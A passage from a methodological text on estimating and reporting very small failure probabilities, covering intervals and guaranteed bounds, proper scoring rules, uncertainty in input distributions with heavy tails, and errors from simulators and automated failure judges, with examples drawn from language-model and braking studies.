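Yao and Tikhonov argue for intervals because many current workflows ignore sampling uncertainty or reduce it to a warning, although later decisions depend on it. An insurer setting a premium or an engineer choosing between two designs needs a range of plausible values rather than a warning. Yao and Tikhonov's approach also lets the user compare the fitted models with the observed data, but this comparison can reject a poor fit only within the observed range, leaving the tail beyond it untested. Until someone measures the coverage of these intervals for failure probabilities, an interval from a fitted tail is a reasoned judgement. Until then, a regulator also has no reason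 to accept the developer's model over a more pessimistic one that fits equally well.

Guaranteed bounds remove that dispute, but they need millions of samples when the probability is small. Someone who requires them for every decision will often learn nothing useful from a run of practical size.

An estimate can be useful even if it is accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Yang and colleagues want estimates to help decide whether a remaining risk is tolerable, where to make repairs before deployment and how to allocate human oversight. If one failure has a probability near 10⁻⁴ and another near 10⁻⁸, a tenfold error in either estimate does not change their ranking. The claim of accuracy has to be based on tests on similar events with known probabilities, because the run itself cannot establish it.

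The choice of score also affects which probability an analyst does best to report. Suppose an analyst thinks that μ is equally likely to be 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁸. The expected failure probability is about 5×10⁻⁷, but reporting 10⁻⁷ minimises the expected squared error on the log scale, so an analyst scored this way does best by reporting about a fifth of the expected probability. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a family of proper scoring rules for probabilities between about 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Under a proper rule, an analyst gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

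In practice, the choice of standard depends mostly on how far the estimate is from the limit. With the worked run:

- If the limit is 10⁻², the 1000 plain samples are enough to approve the system, and importance sampling was unnecessary.
- If the limit is 10⁻⁷, the guaranteed lower bound is enough to reject it.
- If the limit is 10⁻⁵, the estimate is about 12 times below it, which justifies spending more on the question. About 300,000 plain samples without a failure would settle it with 95% confidence, and if μ is 10⁻⁶, such a run has a 74% chance of containing no failure.
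- If the limit is 10⁻⁶, neither the estimate nor any of the bounds can decide.

The author should write down the limit and the standard before the run. Otherwise it is easy to choose a limit and a standard that give the preferred answer.

### When p comes from data

The items so far describe how well the samples estimate μ for a given p, so they cannot show that p is wrong.

Suppose the analyst estimated the rate of the exponential distribution from 400 recordings. The estimated rate has a relative standard error of 5%. Since μ = e^(−13.8·rate), an interval of about ±10% for the rate becomes 2.6×10⁻⁷ to 3.9×10⁻⁶ for μ. This is far wider than the normal interval, and a larger simulation would not shrink it. Reducing this part of the relative standard error to 10% would take about 19,000 recordings. The calculation also assumes that the distribution is exponential up to 13.8, although the largest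 of 400 recordings is typically about 6.

Heavy-tailed inputs have a more severe effect. Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, studied the probability μ that the sum of several independent inputs exceeds a high threshold when the analyst knows the input distribution only from data. With light tails, the sum usually exceeds the threshold because many inputs are moderately large, and ordinary recordings contain such values. With heavy tails, the cause is usually one enormous input. If there are ten inputs and μ is 10⁻⁵, each input is that large with a probability of only about 10⁻⁶, so an analyst would need about a million recordings to expect one example.

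To account for the uncertainty in p, they bootstrapped the recordings 100 times, recomputed the failure probability from each resample, and took a 95% interval from the results. They repeated this on 100 data sets of each size for an event with a probability of about 10⁻⁵. With normally distributed inputs, coverage was above 90% even with 100 recordings, although the intervals at that size were about 10,000 times as wide as the probability itself. With inputs from a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom, coverage was far below 95% when there were fewer than 10⁷ recordings.

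Fitting a generalized Pareto tail to each resample helped, but the result depended on where the tail was set to start. In a test with μ = 5.7×10⁻⁸ and 30 data sets of each size, Huang and colleagues fitted the tail to the largest 5% of the recordings by maximum likelihood. Coverage was about 90% with 10,000 recordings, 27% with 100,000 and zero with a million. The Pareto shape did not quite match the data, and the intervals narrowed around the wrong value as the number of recordings grew. When they fitted the tail to only the largest 0.5%, coverage stayed between 87% and 97%.

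Huang and colleagues therefore advise estimating the tail index of the recordings first. In their tests, one such estimator detected heavy tails from 10,000 recordings but could not measure how severe they were. If the tail is heavy, the analyst should collect well over n/μ recordings, where n is the number of inputs, or treat the estimate as likely to be too low.

Authors can do a sensitivity analysis for p without running the simulator again by keeping the samples and their failure labels and replacing each weight with p′/q for an alternative distribution p′. In the worked example, lowering the rate from 1 to 0.9 raises μ from 10⁻⁶ to 4×10⁻⁶. It also raises the tail index from 0.75 to 0.775, so authors should recompute the diagnostics for each p′. They should report the results in a separate row of the form, because combining them with the sampling error would hide whether the choice of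 p or the sampling needs more work.

### Errors in the simulator and the failure detector

A simulator can be wrong even if p is right. In the braking experiment of Dietrich and colleagues, failures occurred because the simulated car braked less sharply than assumed in the set of starting states. Had it braked as sharply as assumed, the simulator should have produced no failures, and an upper bound on the failure probability would have fallen towards zero with more samples. That bound would be far too low for a real car with weaker brakes, even though it was correct for the simulated one.

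This kind of error can dominate a very small estimate. If there is a 1% chance that the simulator is wrong in a way that makes the true failure probability 10⁻³, this possibility alone contributes 10⁻⁵ to the expected failure probability, ten times the estimate in the worked run. More samples from the same simulator would not change that contribution. Only comparisons with the real system can reduce it, so the form should include any such comparison and the conditions it covered.

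A failure detector can miss real failures or flag safe answers as failures. Suppose an automated judge wrongly flags one safe answer in a thousand. Plain simulation would give a failure probability of about 10⁻³, even if the true value is 10⁻⁶. Importance sampling might give a much lower estimate, because a proposal aimed at real failures seldom produces the ordinary answers that cause most of the false alarms. The two methods would disagree even though the sampling worked as intended.

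Failures that the judge misses lower the estimate. If the judge misses a fifth of all failures at random, the estimate is 20% too low on average. If it consistently misses one kind of failure, the estimate could miss any share of μ, and the judge's labels will not steer a search towards that kind. Comparing the estimate with a large plain sample will not reveal the error if the same judge labels both. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem in most of their tests, because a program can check exactly whether a token appears, and they note that Angell and colleagues relied on a model's ratings.

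People can correct for false alarms by reading perhaps 100 of the flagged samples, drawn with probability proportional to their weights, and multiplying the estimate by the fraction that are real failures. Missed failures are much harder to rule out. If someone reads 300 unflagged answers drawn from p and finds no failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate of missed failures is still 1%. Reading unflagged samples from q is usually more productive, because q generates more answers that are close to failing. Each missed failure found there adds its weight divided by N to the estimate.
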